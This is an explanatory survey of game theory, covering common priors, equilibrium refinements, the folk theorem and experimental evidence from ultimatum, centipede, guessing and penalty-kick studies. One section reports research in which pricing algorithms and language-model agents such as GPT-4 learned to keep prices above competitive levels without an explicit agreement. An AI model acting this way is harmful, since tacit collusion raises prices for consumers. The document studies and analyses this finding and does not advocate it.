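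Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that rational players nearly must have common priors, because a prior has to come from somewhere. If Iris thinks she is more optimistic than Hugo only because chance gave them different genes, she has no reason to trust her own optimism over his pessimism. People with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from. This argument counts against differences that both sides regard as accidents of birth, but it does not show that two strangers assign the same probabilities to next summer's weather. The economist Herbert Gintis attributes common priors to a common culture, so on his view an economist has to check whether the players share a culture.

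### A hundred emails

Harsanyi's method assumes that the common prior is common knowledge. In 1989 the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a lot can depend on the difference between common knowledge and something very close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* presents his example with two players named Lizzi and Joanna.

Lizzi and Joanna must each choose A or B. There is a 51% chance that A is the right choice for both, and otherwise B is. They get 2 each if both choose correctly and 0 if both choose wrongly. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B loses 4. Only Lizzi learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer emails Joanna's. Each computer automatically confirms every email it receives, so the exchange continues until an email is lost, which happens to one in a hundred. Each player sees how many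 emails their own computer sent.

If A is right, Lizzi should choose A whatever Joanna does. If Joanna receives nothing, then either A is right or the first email was lost, and the probability that A is right is about 99%. So Joanna should choose A too.

Now suppose B is right and Lizzi's computer has sent one email but received no reply. Either her email or the reply went astray. Her email is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.25%, because a reply can go astray only if her email arrived. If her email was lost, Joanna received nothing and chooses A. By choosing B, Lizzi would average at most 0.5025 × (−4) + 0.4975 × 2, or about −1, whereas she can't lose anything by choosing A. So she chooses A, although she knows that B is right.

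The same arithmetic applies to Joanna if her computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, then to Lizzi after two emails, and so on. The computers typically exchange about a hundred emails, after which Lizzi and Joanna both know that B is right, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. They still choose A. If both had seen at the start that B was right, they could have chosen B and earned 2 each.

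Rubinstein found the result paradoxical because it is hard to imagine real people choosing A after so many confirmations. The argument works only if each player is sure that the other can follow every step.

### Predictions at the mercy of distant beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that Rubinstein's example is typical. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players that is consistent with their being rational, thinking everyone else is rational, and so on. Both designs are rationalizable for Nash's two plug manufacturers, because each firm should choose A if it is confident that the other will, and likewise for B.

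Suppose an economist could measure, with only tiny errors, the first twenty levels of the two firms' beliefs about the payoffs and about each other's beliefs. By Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, some types that fit the measurements have A as their only rationalizable choice, and others that fit equally well have only B. These unique choices survive further small changes in beliefs, but when both choices are rationalizable, a small change can rule one out. An economist who uses an extra principle to select one equilibrium is therefore relying on beliefs at levels too high for anyone to observe. The only safe predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a safe prediction because no belief makes cooperation a best reply. In the plug game, no prediction about either firm's design is safe.

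The theorem requires that, for each action, there be some possible payoffs, however unlikely, that would make it best whatever the others do, as A is for Lizzi 51% of the time. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* argues that this condition is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. If everyone is certain that no manufacturer could profit from a mismatched plug, the chain of reasoning cannot start.

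It also depends on players reasoning without limit. Heifetz and Kets (2018) showed in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* that if players allow a small chance that others reason only a few steps ahead, a game with several rationalizable outcomes can still have several after beliefs change slightly. Without a unique prediction, an economist still has to explain why the firms settle on one design rather than the other.

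## Games with many equilibria, from the 1970s

Many of the games that economists studied in the 1970s have several Nash equilibria, a problem Luce and Raiffa had pointed out in 1957. In such games, a theorist can know every payoff and still be unable to predict what the players will do.

Two hunters, for example, set out separately. It takes both of them to catch a stag. Either can catch hares alone, but catches fewer if the other is after hares too. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field, uses these payoffs:

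| | Hunter 2 goes for stag | Hunter 2 goes for hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 goes for stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1 goes for hares | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If each hunter expects the other to go for the stag, neither gains by switching to hares, since the switch would lower the payoff from 4 to 3. If each expects the other to go for hares, neither gains by switching to the stag, since the payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The theory allows both outcomes, though hunting the stag together gives each hunter twice the payoff.

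Some equilibria also depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In one equilibrium for a single town in Selten's chain-store game, the newcomer enters and the chain shares the market. In another, the chain plans a price war and the newcomer stays out. The plan costs the chain nothing as long as nobody enters, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. But if the newcomer did enter, the chain would share the market, because it would break even by sharing and lose money by fighting.

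### Threats and mistakes

In 1965 Selten proposed subgame perfection as a remedy. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and that can be played as a game of its own. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The chain's choice after entry is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to share, so the equilibrium that relies on the empty threat is not subgame perfect.

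It passes again if the chain knows slightly less. Suppose a newcomer to a ferry route can enter with a new ship or an old one, and the established company must respond before it sees which ship the newcomer chose. The newcomer's payoff is listed first.

| | Company shares | Company fights |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Newcomer enters with new ship | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Newcomer enters with old ship | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

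Fighting is worse for the company whichever ship arrives. But the company does not know which ship it faces, so no subgame starts at its choice, and the equilibrium in which it threatens to fight and the newcomer stays out is subgame perfect. Harsanyi's games have the same problem. Manea (2016) points out in *Equilibrium Refinements* that when payoffs depend on an opening move by chance, the only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash's condition.

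In 1975 Selten therefore gave each player a small chance of taking any available action by mistake. A "trembling-hand perfect" equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as that chance shrinks to zero. A newcomer who plans to stay out now occasionally enters by mistake. Fighting lowers the company's payoff by 1 each time, so the company plans to share, and the newcomer chooses to enter with the new ship.

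The definition is too permissive because it accepts an equilibrium if at least one pattern of mistakes supports it. If one number in the example changes so that the company earns 3 by fighting the old ship, the newcomer still has no reason to use that ship, which always earns it nothing. But if more than a third of accidental entries involve the old ship, the company should fight, and staying out, the equilibrium Selten wanted to exclude, becomes trembling-hand perfect. In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed that worse mistakes should be far rarer, which resolves this example but not others.

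### Beliefs after a surprise

Kreps and Wilson added players' beliefs to the definition of equilibrium in 1982. In their sequential equilibrium, every player who has to move assigns probabilities to what has happened so far, and the player's plan must be a best reply given those probabilities. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by the ordinary rules of probability wherever possible. After a move that should never occur, they need only be the limit of beliefs that increasingly rare mistakes would produce. With the payoffs in the table, no belief about the ship makes fighting worthwhile, so the threat fails. Kreps and Wilson needed this concept for their account of price wars. Van Damme notes that for almost all payoffs it yields the same equilibria as Selten's trembles, so its main contribution was a way to argue about which beliefs are plausible.

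In 1987 In-Koo Cho and Kreps showed how implausible a sequential equilibrium can be. In their example, a bully meets a stranger, who has a nine in ten chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. A strong stranger prefers beer for breakfast, and a weak one prefers quiche. The bully sees the breakfast and wants to fight only a weak stranger. Having the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the stranger, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. In one sequential equilibrium the stranger always eats quiche, because the bully would assume a beer drinker was weak and fight.

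Their intuitive criterion rules out that belief. A weak stranger earns 3 with quiche and could earn at most 2 with beer, even if the bully did nothing. A strong one earns 2 with quiche and could earn 3 with beer. Only a strong stranger could gain from ordering beer, so the bully should conclude that beer drinkers are strong and leave them alone. Strong strangers would then switch to beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails the test, while the equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer passes.

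The same reasoning gives a strange result in Spence's job market. Suppose low-ability workers produce 1, high-ability workers produce 2, and employers pay the average output they expect. Employers can see a worker's education but not their ability. Education teaches nothing, and a unit of it costs a low-ability worker 1 and a high-ability worker ½. If one worker in a hundred has low ability and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.99. A high-ability worker would gain by buying 0.015 units of education if employers then paid 2, but a low-ability worker would not, so the intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium. In the only equilibrium left, high-ability workers buy a full unit and keep 1.5, while the others earn 1. Everyone is worse off than if nobody studied, and the result is the same if only one worker in a million has low ability.

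The inference would also fail if employers relied on it. If they took 0.015 units as proof of high ability, they would take its absence as proof of low ability and pay workers without it 1. Low-ability workers would then buy it too, so it would no longer be evidence of high ability.

### Why no refinement won

Suppose Jonas can take 2 for certain, leaving Kay nothing, or go to meet her at one of two cafés without arranging which. If they meet at his favorite, he gets 3 and she gets 1. If they meet at hers, he gets 1 and she gets 3. If they miss each other, both get nothing. In one equilibrium Jonas takes the 2 because he expects that Kay would go to her favorite café, where he could get only 1. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, sequential, and even proper in Myerson's sense.

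But if Jonas turns down the 2, Kay can reason that he must be hoping for 3, since he would get only 1 at her café. She should therefore go to his café, so he should turn down the 2. Theorists call this forward induction, and Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made it central to their work on stable equilibria in 1986. Harsanyi and Selten reached the opposite answer in 1988. They argued that once Jonas has turned down the 2, the remaining game is symmetric between him and Kay, so its solution must be too. In that solution, each goes to their own favorite café three times in four and Jonas averages only ¾, so he should take the 2. If he doesn't, Kay must assume he made a mistake.

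Van Damme regards both positions as coherent and leaves the choice to the reader. The positions differ on whether the way people arrived at a situation should affect how they play it, and mathematics cannot settle that. Forward induction also has odd consequences. If the sure 2 is removed and Jonas can publicly burn 1 before choosing a café, burning it makes sense only if he expects to meet at his own café, so Kay would go there and he would end up with 2. If he burns nothing, he must be hoping for more than 2, so she should still go to his café, and he gets 3 because he had the option of burning money and didn't use it.

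Even backward reasoning has a weak point. Jonas may take a dollar or leave it. If he leaves it, it becomes two dollars, which Kay may take. If she leaves them, Jonas can take four dollars or let each of them have three. He would take the four, so Kay should take the two, so Jonas should take the one at the start. If he leaves it instead, the theory has failed to predict his first move, yet its advice to Kay still depends on its prediction of his next one. Philip Reny argued in the early 1990s that nobody can still take rationality for granted after such a move. In 1995 Aumann published a proof that common knowledge of rationality does imply the backward solution.

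A refinement is a rule for interpreting moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. Ordinary observations of equilibrium play provide no evidence about such moves, so theorists had to judge the rules by their intuitions about examples, and those intuitions conflicted.

### Choosing by risk

Refinements of this kind cannot choose between stag and hares, because in each equilibrium either hunter would lose by switching alone. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that picks one equilibrium in every game. One of their criteria, risk dominance, compares what players lose by abandoning each equilibrium alone. A hunter loses 1 by abandoning the stag equilibrium and 2 by abandoning the hare equilibrium. The product of the two hunters' losses is 1 for the stag equilibrium and 4 for the hare equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Put another way, a hunter does better on average by hunting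 the stag only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to hunt it.

Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless chose the stag, because they ranked an equilibrium that is better for everyone above a safer one. Aumann argued that talking beforehand would not create the necessary trust. Even a hunter who intends to catch hares gets 3 instead of 2 if the other goes for the stag, so a hunter would promise to hunt stag whatever he intended. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and proposed a theory based on risk alone.

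In 1993 Hans Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance by adding uncertainty about the payoffs, in a model economists call a global game. Suppose hares give each hunter *x* if both hunt them and *x* + 1 to a hunter who hunts them alone, with the stag's payoffs unchanged. In the table, *x* = 2. Beforehand *x* could be anything from −1 to 4, and each hunter then sees it with a tiny private error. If *x* is below 0, hunting the stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if *x* is above 3, hunting hares is.

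A hunter who sees 3 thinks there is an even chance that the other saw more than 3 and will hunt hares. Hunting stag then yields at most 2 on average and hunting hares at least 3, so this hunter chooses hares. A hunter who sees slightly less than 3 knows this and does the same, and the argument continues downward. A similar argument for stag continues upward from 0. The two arguments meet at *x* = 1.5, where a hunter who gives the other an even chance of hunting stag is indifferent, because 4 × ½ = *x* + ½. At *x* = 2 both hunt hares, although both are nearly sure that hunting stag together would give them twice as much.

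Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used this method in 1998 to explain when speculators attack a currency. But the prediction depends on the kind of uncertainty. Public information can restore both equilibria, and Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that other tiny doubts would lead players to hunt the stag.

### How patient cooperators must be

Repeated games have far more equilibria than any of these. In his comments on the RAND experiment, Nash described one in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. This is an equilibrium only if the players care enough about the future, and the minimum is easy to work out.

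In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 10. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit in the next round. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Against an opponent who follows Nash's strategy, cooperating forever is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Defecting now brings 10 once and −1 in every later round:

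10 − δ − δ² − … = 10 − δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 − δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ 10 − 11δ, so δ must be at least 9/11, or about 0.82. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 1. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 6. If δ is only the probability of another round, a game at the threshold lasts five and a half rounds on average.

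The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. No harsher threat exists, since either player can secure −1 by always defecting. Below 9/11, therefore, no strategies can sustain cooperation in every round.

### The folk theorem

Above the threshold, constant cooperation is only one possible outcome. Suppose player 2 alone defects in every sixth round and both cooperate in the other five. Player 2 then averages 2.5 per round and player 1 averages −5/6. This is still better for player 1 than the −1 from permanent defection, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement too.

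Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repetition has such effects, and they call the result the folk theorem because nobody is sure who proved it first. The early version relied on punishing a deviator forever, even when the punishers would rather stop. The American economists Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version with credible punishments in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when he or she replies as well as possible. With two players, any feasible average payoffs that give both more than their minimax payoffs can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium, if δ is close enough to 1. After a deviation, each player minimaxes the other for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. Any departure from the punishment restarts it.

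With three or more players, those who carry out a punishment may need a reward afterwards, which the deviator must not share. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Their counterexample has three players who each get 1 if all choose the same of two options, and 0 otherwise, so punishing one means punishing all. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options from each other. But whatever probabilities the three use, two of them give the same option a probability of at least ½, and the remaining player can choose that option and get at least ¼. As a result, no equilibrium of the repeated game can have an average payoff below ¼.

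The folk theorem also assumes that players see each other's actions. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended it to games in which players see only a noisy public result, such as a partnership's profit. The main condition is that the results let players distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

### An explanation or an excuse

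The folk theorem can be read as an explanation of how selfish people can cooperate without contracts or courts, but only if they value the future enough, notice cheating, and have no known last round. Read this way, it accounts for cartels that monitor their members' prices. It can also be read as ruling out almost nothing. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and always defecting is among them however patient the players are.

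The second reading is right about predictions for patient players. An economist who observes a cartel, a price war or an unequal truce can fit an equilibrium to any of them afterwards. Long games with a fixed end have the same problem, although Kreps and Wilson's work on reputation seemed to give sharper answers there. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a tiny chance of facing an "irrational" opponent can support nearly any of the same payoffs, depending on which irrationality the economist assumes. The theory predicts more about impatient players. It rules out steady cooperation below the threshold of 9/11, and experimenters can test that.

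### Algorithms that set prices

Firms that charge high prices without an agreement face the same problem as the prisoners, since each could gain by undercutting the others. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), economists began to ask around 2015 whether pricing software might solve this problem on its own. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the one-round Nash price. They responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. However, such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

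Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with language models that need no such training. Two copies of GPT-4 each set a price in each of 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. They could communicate only through prices. Each unit cost 1 to make, the Nash price for a single round was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually wins sales, the average price late in the runs was 1.69. When the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 with the second wording.

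The models' notes contain worries about price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The models also tended to follow a rival's price cut, which Fish and colleagues interpret as a scheme of rewards and punishments.

The measured punishments look too weak to deter undercutting, though. With the wording that produced the highest prices, a model responded to a rival's price cut by lowering its own next price by about a tenth as much, and roughly half of that response faded each round. Each firm earns 33.75 a round at the monopoly price. The market's demand formula implies that the best undercut would earn about 41, a gain of about 7, while retaliation on that scale would cost the undercutter less than 3 in total. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary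 fluctuations behind these estimates. Unless it does, the high prices depend on the models' reluctance to undercut, and a folk-theorem equilibrium describes them poorly.

A test of patience was also inconclusive. Fish and colleagues told the models that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69, which they took as a sign of how robust high prices are. But if the punishment is a permanent return to the Nash price, which earns each firm 22.29 a round, the calculation used for the prisoner's dilemma shows that firms in this market could sustain the monopoly price as long as they value the next round's profit at about 0.39 or more of today's. A mild preference for early profit should therefore change nothing.

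*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) analyzes a repeated pricing game and simulates it with agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. It finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one firm is less patient than the other, because the less patient firm has more to gain by undercutting. Large differences in patience matter more than small ones.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that German petrol stations earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, but that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers could not observe the software itself, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

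## Game theory in the laboratory, from 1982

Experiments with people, like simulations of pricing software, leave it unclear whether an outcome comes from an equilibrium or from a quirk of the players. Experimenters reduce this problem by choosing games with a single precise prediction. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in the subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer keeps nearly everything.

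The subjects played for at most 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the average offer as 37% of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

Ken Binmore and two colleagues replied in 1985 that one lopsided game was a poor test. In their version, a responder who rejected a split of 100 pence could propose a split of 25 pence, so in theory the proposer should open with an offer of about 25. Most first-time proposers offered about half. But when the responders then played as proposers, their most common offer was close to 25. This is weaker evidence for selfishness than it seems, because the instructions had asked subjects to do the experimenters a favor by winning as much as they could.

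Students were also an unusual sample. In industrial societies the most common offer is half, according to the anthropologist Henrich (2000). He took the game to the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where the average offer was 26% and responders rejected only one offer in 21. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, extended the work to fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some villagers in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, since a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt. A player's age or wealth did not explain the offers, which were higher in groups where people traded in markets and worked with non-relatives.

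### Putting fairness into the payoffs

Rejecting money does not violate the axioms of expected utility, which leave open what people want. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that a player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* has the utility

*U* = *x* − α(*y* − *x*) when behind, and *U* = *x* − β(*x* − *y*) when ahead.

The constants α and β measure how much the player dislikes each kind of inequality. A responder offered a share *s* below one half gets a payoff of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the responder accepts only if *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α). If α = 1, the smallest acceptable share is a third. A purely selfish proposer who doesn't know the responder's α may therefore sensibly offer 40%. Game theory applies as before, with new payoffs.

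Fear of rejection explains part of the generosity. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the average gift is about 28% of the money, according to a 2011 survey by Christoph Engel.

A utility function over the final split still cannot explain responders' choices. Armin Falk and two colleagues showed this in 2003 by giving proposers only two options, one of which was to keep 8 and offer 2. Responders rejected the offer of 2 about 44% of the time when the alternative was an even split, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to offer nothing. A defender of utility theory can answer by counting the option the proposer passed up as part of the outcome, as some do for Allais's choices.

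### Passing when one should take

Fairness matters less in the centipede game, which McKelvey and Palfrey studied in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). It is a longer relative of the game in which Jonas may take a dollar or leave it. Two players take turns either taking the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller pile, or passing, which doubles both piles. In the four-move version, the first player can take 40 cents and leave 10. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. But by the same backward reasoning as in Jonas's game, the first player should take immediately, so the two get only 50 cents in total instead of $8.

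First players took at once in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games both players passed to the end. McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation resembles Kreps and Wilson's account of price wars. If even a few people are altruists who always pass, selfish players gain by passing for a while too. A first player who takes at once gets 40 cents. One who passes gets 20 cents if the other player then takes, and can have $1.60 if the other player passes, so passing is better on average if the other player passes more than one time in seven. In the four-move games with these stakes, second players passed about 60% of the time, so first players who followed the equilibrium strategy and took at once earned less than they could have expected from passing.

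Altruism cannot be the whole explanation. McKelvey and Palfrey, with Mark Fey, ran a version in which the total payoff never grew, so passing could not make both players better off (*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, 1996). Taking at once was both the equilibrium and the fair outcome, but subjects still often passed. Experience moves play toward the equilibrium to some extent. A ten-round replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved toward the equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

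### Two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied people's reasoning by asking groups of 15 to 18 to each choose a number from 0 to 100. A prize of 20 marks went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average or, in other sessions, half of it. In the two-thirds version, the target can't exceed 66.7, so nobody should choose more than that. If nobody does, nobody should choose more than 44.4, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

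Nobody chose 0 in the first round. The average was 37 in the two-thirds sessions and 27 in the one-half sessions. Nagel supposed that people start from 50, the average of random choices, and multiply by the fraction *p* once for each step of reasoning. Someone who takes *n* steps then chooses 50*p*ⁿ, so for two-thirds the first three steps give 33, 22 and 15. Almost half the choices were near the values for one or two steps, and no more than a tenth were at three steps or beyond.

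The prize was fixed and went to the best guess, so a preference for fairness can explain little here. The average was 37, which made the winning number about 25, close to the guess produced by two steps of reasoning. A perfect reasoner who knew how the others would guess would have chosen that number rather than 0. The assumption that all players correctly predict one another therefore fails. A theorist can change the payoffs of the ultimatum game to account for a responder's resentment, but no plausible change to the payoffs would make all the players' guesses about one another correct.

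Over four rounds the chosen numbers fell toward 0, and in the sessions where the target was half the average, more than half of the final choices were below 1. Players did not reason more deeply in later rounds, since the most common choice was still about two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. Most players moved toward the number that would have won the previous round, which is closer to Nash's mass-action interpretation of equilibrium than to his account of ideally rational players.

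### Three models of imperfect players

Theorists have tried to keep the useful part of equilibrium while allowing for limited reasoning and mistakes. Their models are easiest to compare on a game that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play once for money in 2001. The payoffs are in cents, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
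| Player 1 chooses bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses top half the time, whatever the size of the large prize, because this keeps player 2 indifferent between left and right. With a prize of 320, player 2 chooses left one time in eight. When Goeree and Holt set the large prize at 80, both players split about evenly, as the theory predicts. When they set it at 320, 96% of those in player 1's position chose top, far from the predicted 50%, and 16% of those in player 2's position chose left, close to the predicted 12.5%.

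In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-*k* player makes the best reply to level *k* − 1. Here player 1 at level 1 chooses top, which averages 180 against random play, while bottom averages 60. Player 2 at level 1 is indifferent, so player 1 at level 2 still chooses top. Player 2 at level 2 expects top and chooses right.

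The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, assumes a population of players at different levels. The share of people at level *k* is *e*^(−τ)τ^*k*/*k*!, where τ is the average number of steps, often around 1.5. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else is at a lower level, in the correct relative proportions. With τ = 1.5, 22% are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. In player 1's position, half of level 0 and everyone above it choose top, a total of 89%. In player 2's position, levels 0 and 1 split evenly and everyone else chooses right, so 28% choose left.

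McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the idea that players predict each other correctly but let them make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the usual form, a player chooses A over B with probability

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is expected utility and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 choice is random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The two players' probabilities must also be consistent with each other. With λ = 0.05 per cent of payoff, the solution has top at 82% and left at 22%. Against 82% top, right is worth about 25 cents more to player 2 than left, and the formula gives left a probability of 22%. Against 22% left, top is worth about 30 cents more to player 1, and the formula returns 82%.

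| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

All three models capture people's attraction to the 320, which Nash's theory misses. Each also has a free parameter, and critics have complained that quantal response can fit too much. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that if the modeler may choose any pattern of errors, the model can reproduce any behavior in a single game. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* argues in reply that sensible conditions on the errors restore strong predictions. One such condition is that players choose the better option more often than the worse one. In Goeree and Holt's game, this condition alone forces top above 50% and left between 12.5% and 50%, whatever the precision.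 The observed choices fall inside this region, but they could easily have fallen outside it.

### Serves and penalties

Equilibrium predicts play more accurately when people play a zero-sum game often and for high stakes. Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment is the usual laboratory benchmark. Each player shows an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards, and player 2 wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both players show the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and player 1 wins 40% of rounds. Over 105 rounds with 25 pairs, player 1 won about 41% of rounds. Player 1 showed the joker 36% of the time and player 2 showed it 43%. In 1990, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal analysed the same data player by player and found much poorer agreement with equilibrium. Individuals departed from the equilibrium proportions,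 and their choices depended on earlier rounds, a pattern that an alert opponent could have exploited.

A tennis server chooses a side much as O'Neill's subjects chose a card. If server and receiver both play their equilibrium mixtures, serves to the left and to the right must win equally often, since otherwise the server would use the better side more. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this on ten matches between top players, dividing the serves into 40 sets by server and court. They rejected equal winning rates at the 5% level in one set, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. The players switched sides too often for their choices to be truly random, though less often than laboratory subjects do. With so few serves, the test could have missed small departures from equilibrium. In 2023 Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders used nearly half a million serves and found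 that men's winning rates fitted the theory very closely and women's somewhat less well. Better-ranked players came closer to the theory.

Scoring rates are available for penalty kicks. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 kicks from professional matches and sorted them by whether the ball and the goalkeeper went to the kicker's stronger side.

| Kicks scored | Keeper goes to strong side | Keeper goes to weak side |
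|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to strong side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kicker shoots to weak side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for calculating Holmes and Moriarty's odds predicts that a soccer player taking a penalty will shoot to the strong side 61.5% of the time and that the goalkeeper will dive to that side 58.0% of the time. Palacios-Huerta found that the actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%. He also found no pattern from one kick to the next that an opponent could have used.

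Researchers disagree about whether professionals can transfer this skill to other settings. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had Spanish professional footballers play O'Neill's card game and a card version of the penalty kick. They reported that the footballers played the equilibrium mixtures and students did not. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested professional poker players, bridge players and American soccer players, and found none of them closer to equilibrium than students. Wooders then reanalyzed the Spanish data. Footballers who had used a card too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too rarely in the second, as if correcting the totals, and in this and other respects the students fitted the theory better. Studies of chess players in the centipede game also conflict. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2009 that grandmasters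 always ended the game at the first move, while Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff found in 2011 that chess players hardly ever did.

The field evidence is strong for tennis and football. But the laboratory results suggest that a server may learn to serve unpredictably without acquiring a general ability to randomize.

### Cooperation with no known end

The RAND experiment of 1950 had a fixed last round, so it could not test the folk theorem. Later experimenters ended each game by a random draw, so the chance of another round serves as δ, the value of the next round. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared such games with games of a known length. Subjects cooperated less than 10% of the time when there was no further round, and almost 40% when the chance of another was three in four. They also cooperated more in games with a random end than in games of the same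 expected length with a known end, as the theory predicts.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette varied both δ and the reward for mutual cooperation, and had subjects play dozens of these games against changing partners. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, while a lone defector got 50 and the cooperating partner 12. The table gives the smallest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, and the smallest at which a player does better to begin by cooperating when the partner is equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to always defect. The second threshold comes from the risk-dominance test used for the stag hunt.

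| Points each for mutual cooperation | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium above δ = | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Cooperation pays at even odds above δ = | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperative choices when δ = ½ | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| Cooperative choices when δ = ¾ | 20% | 59% | 76% |

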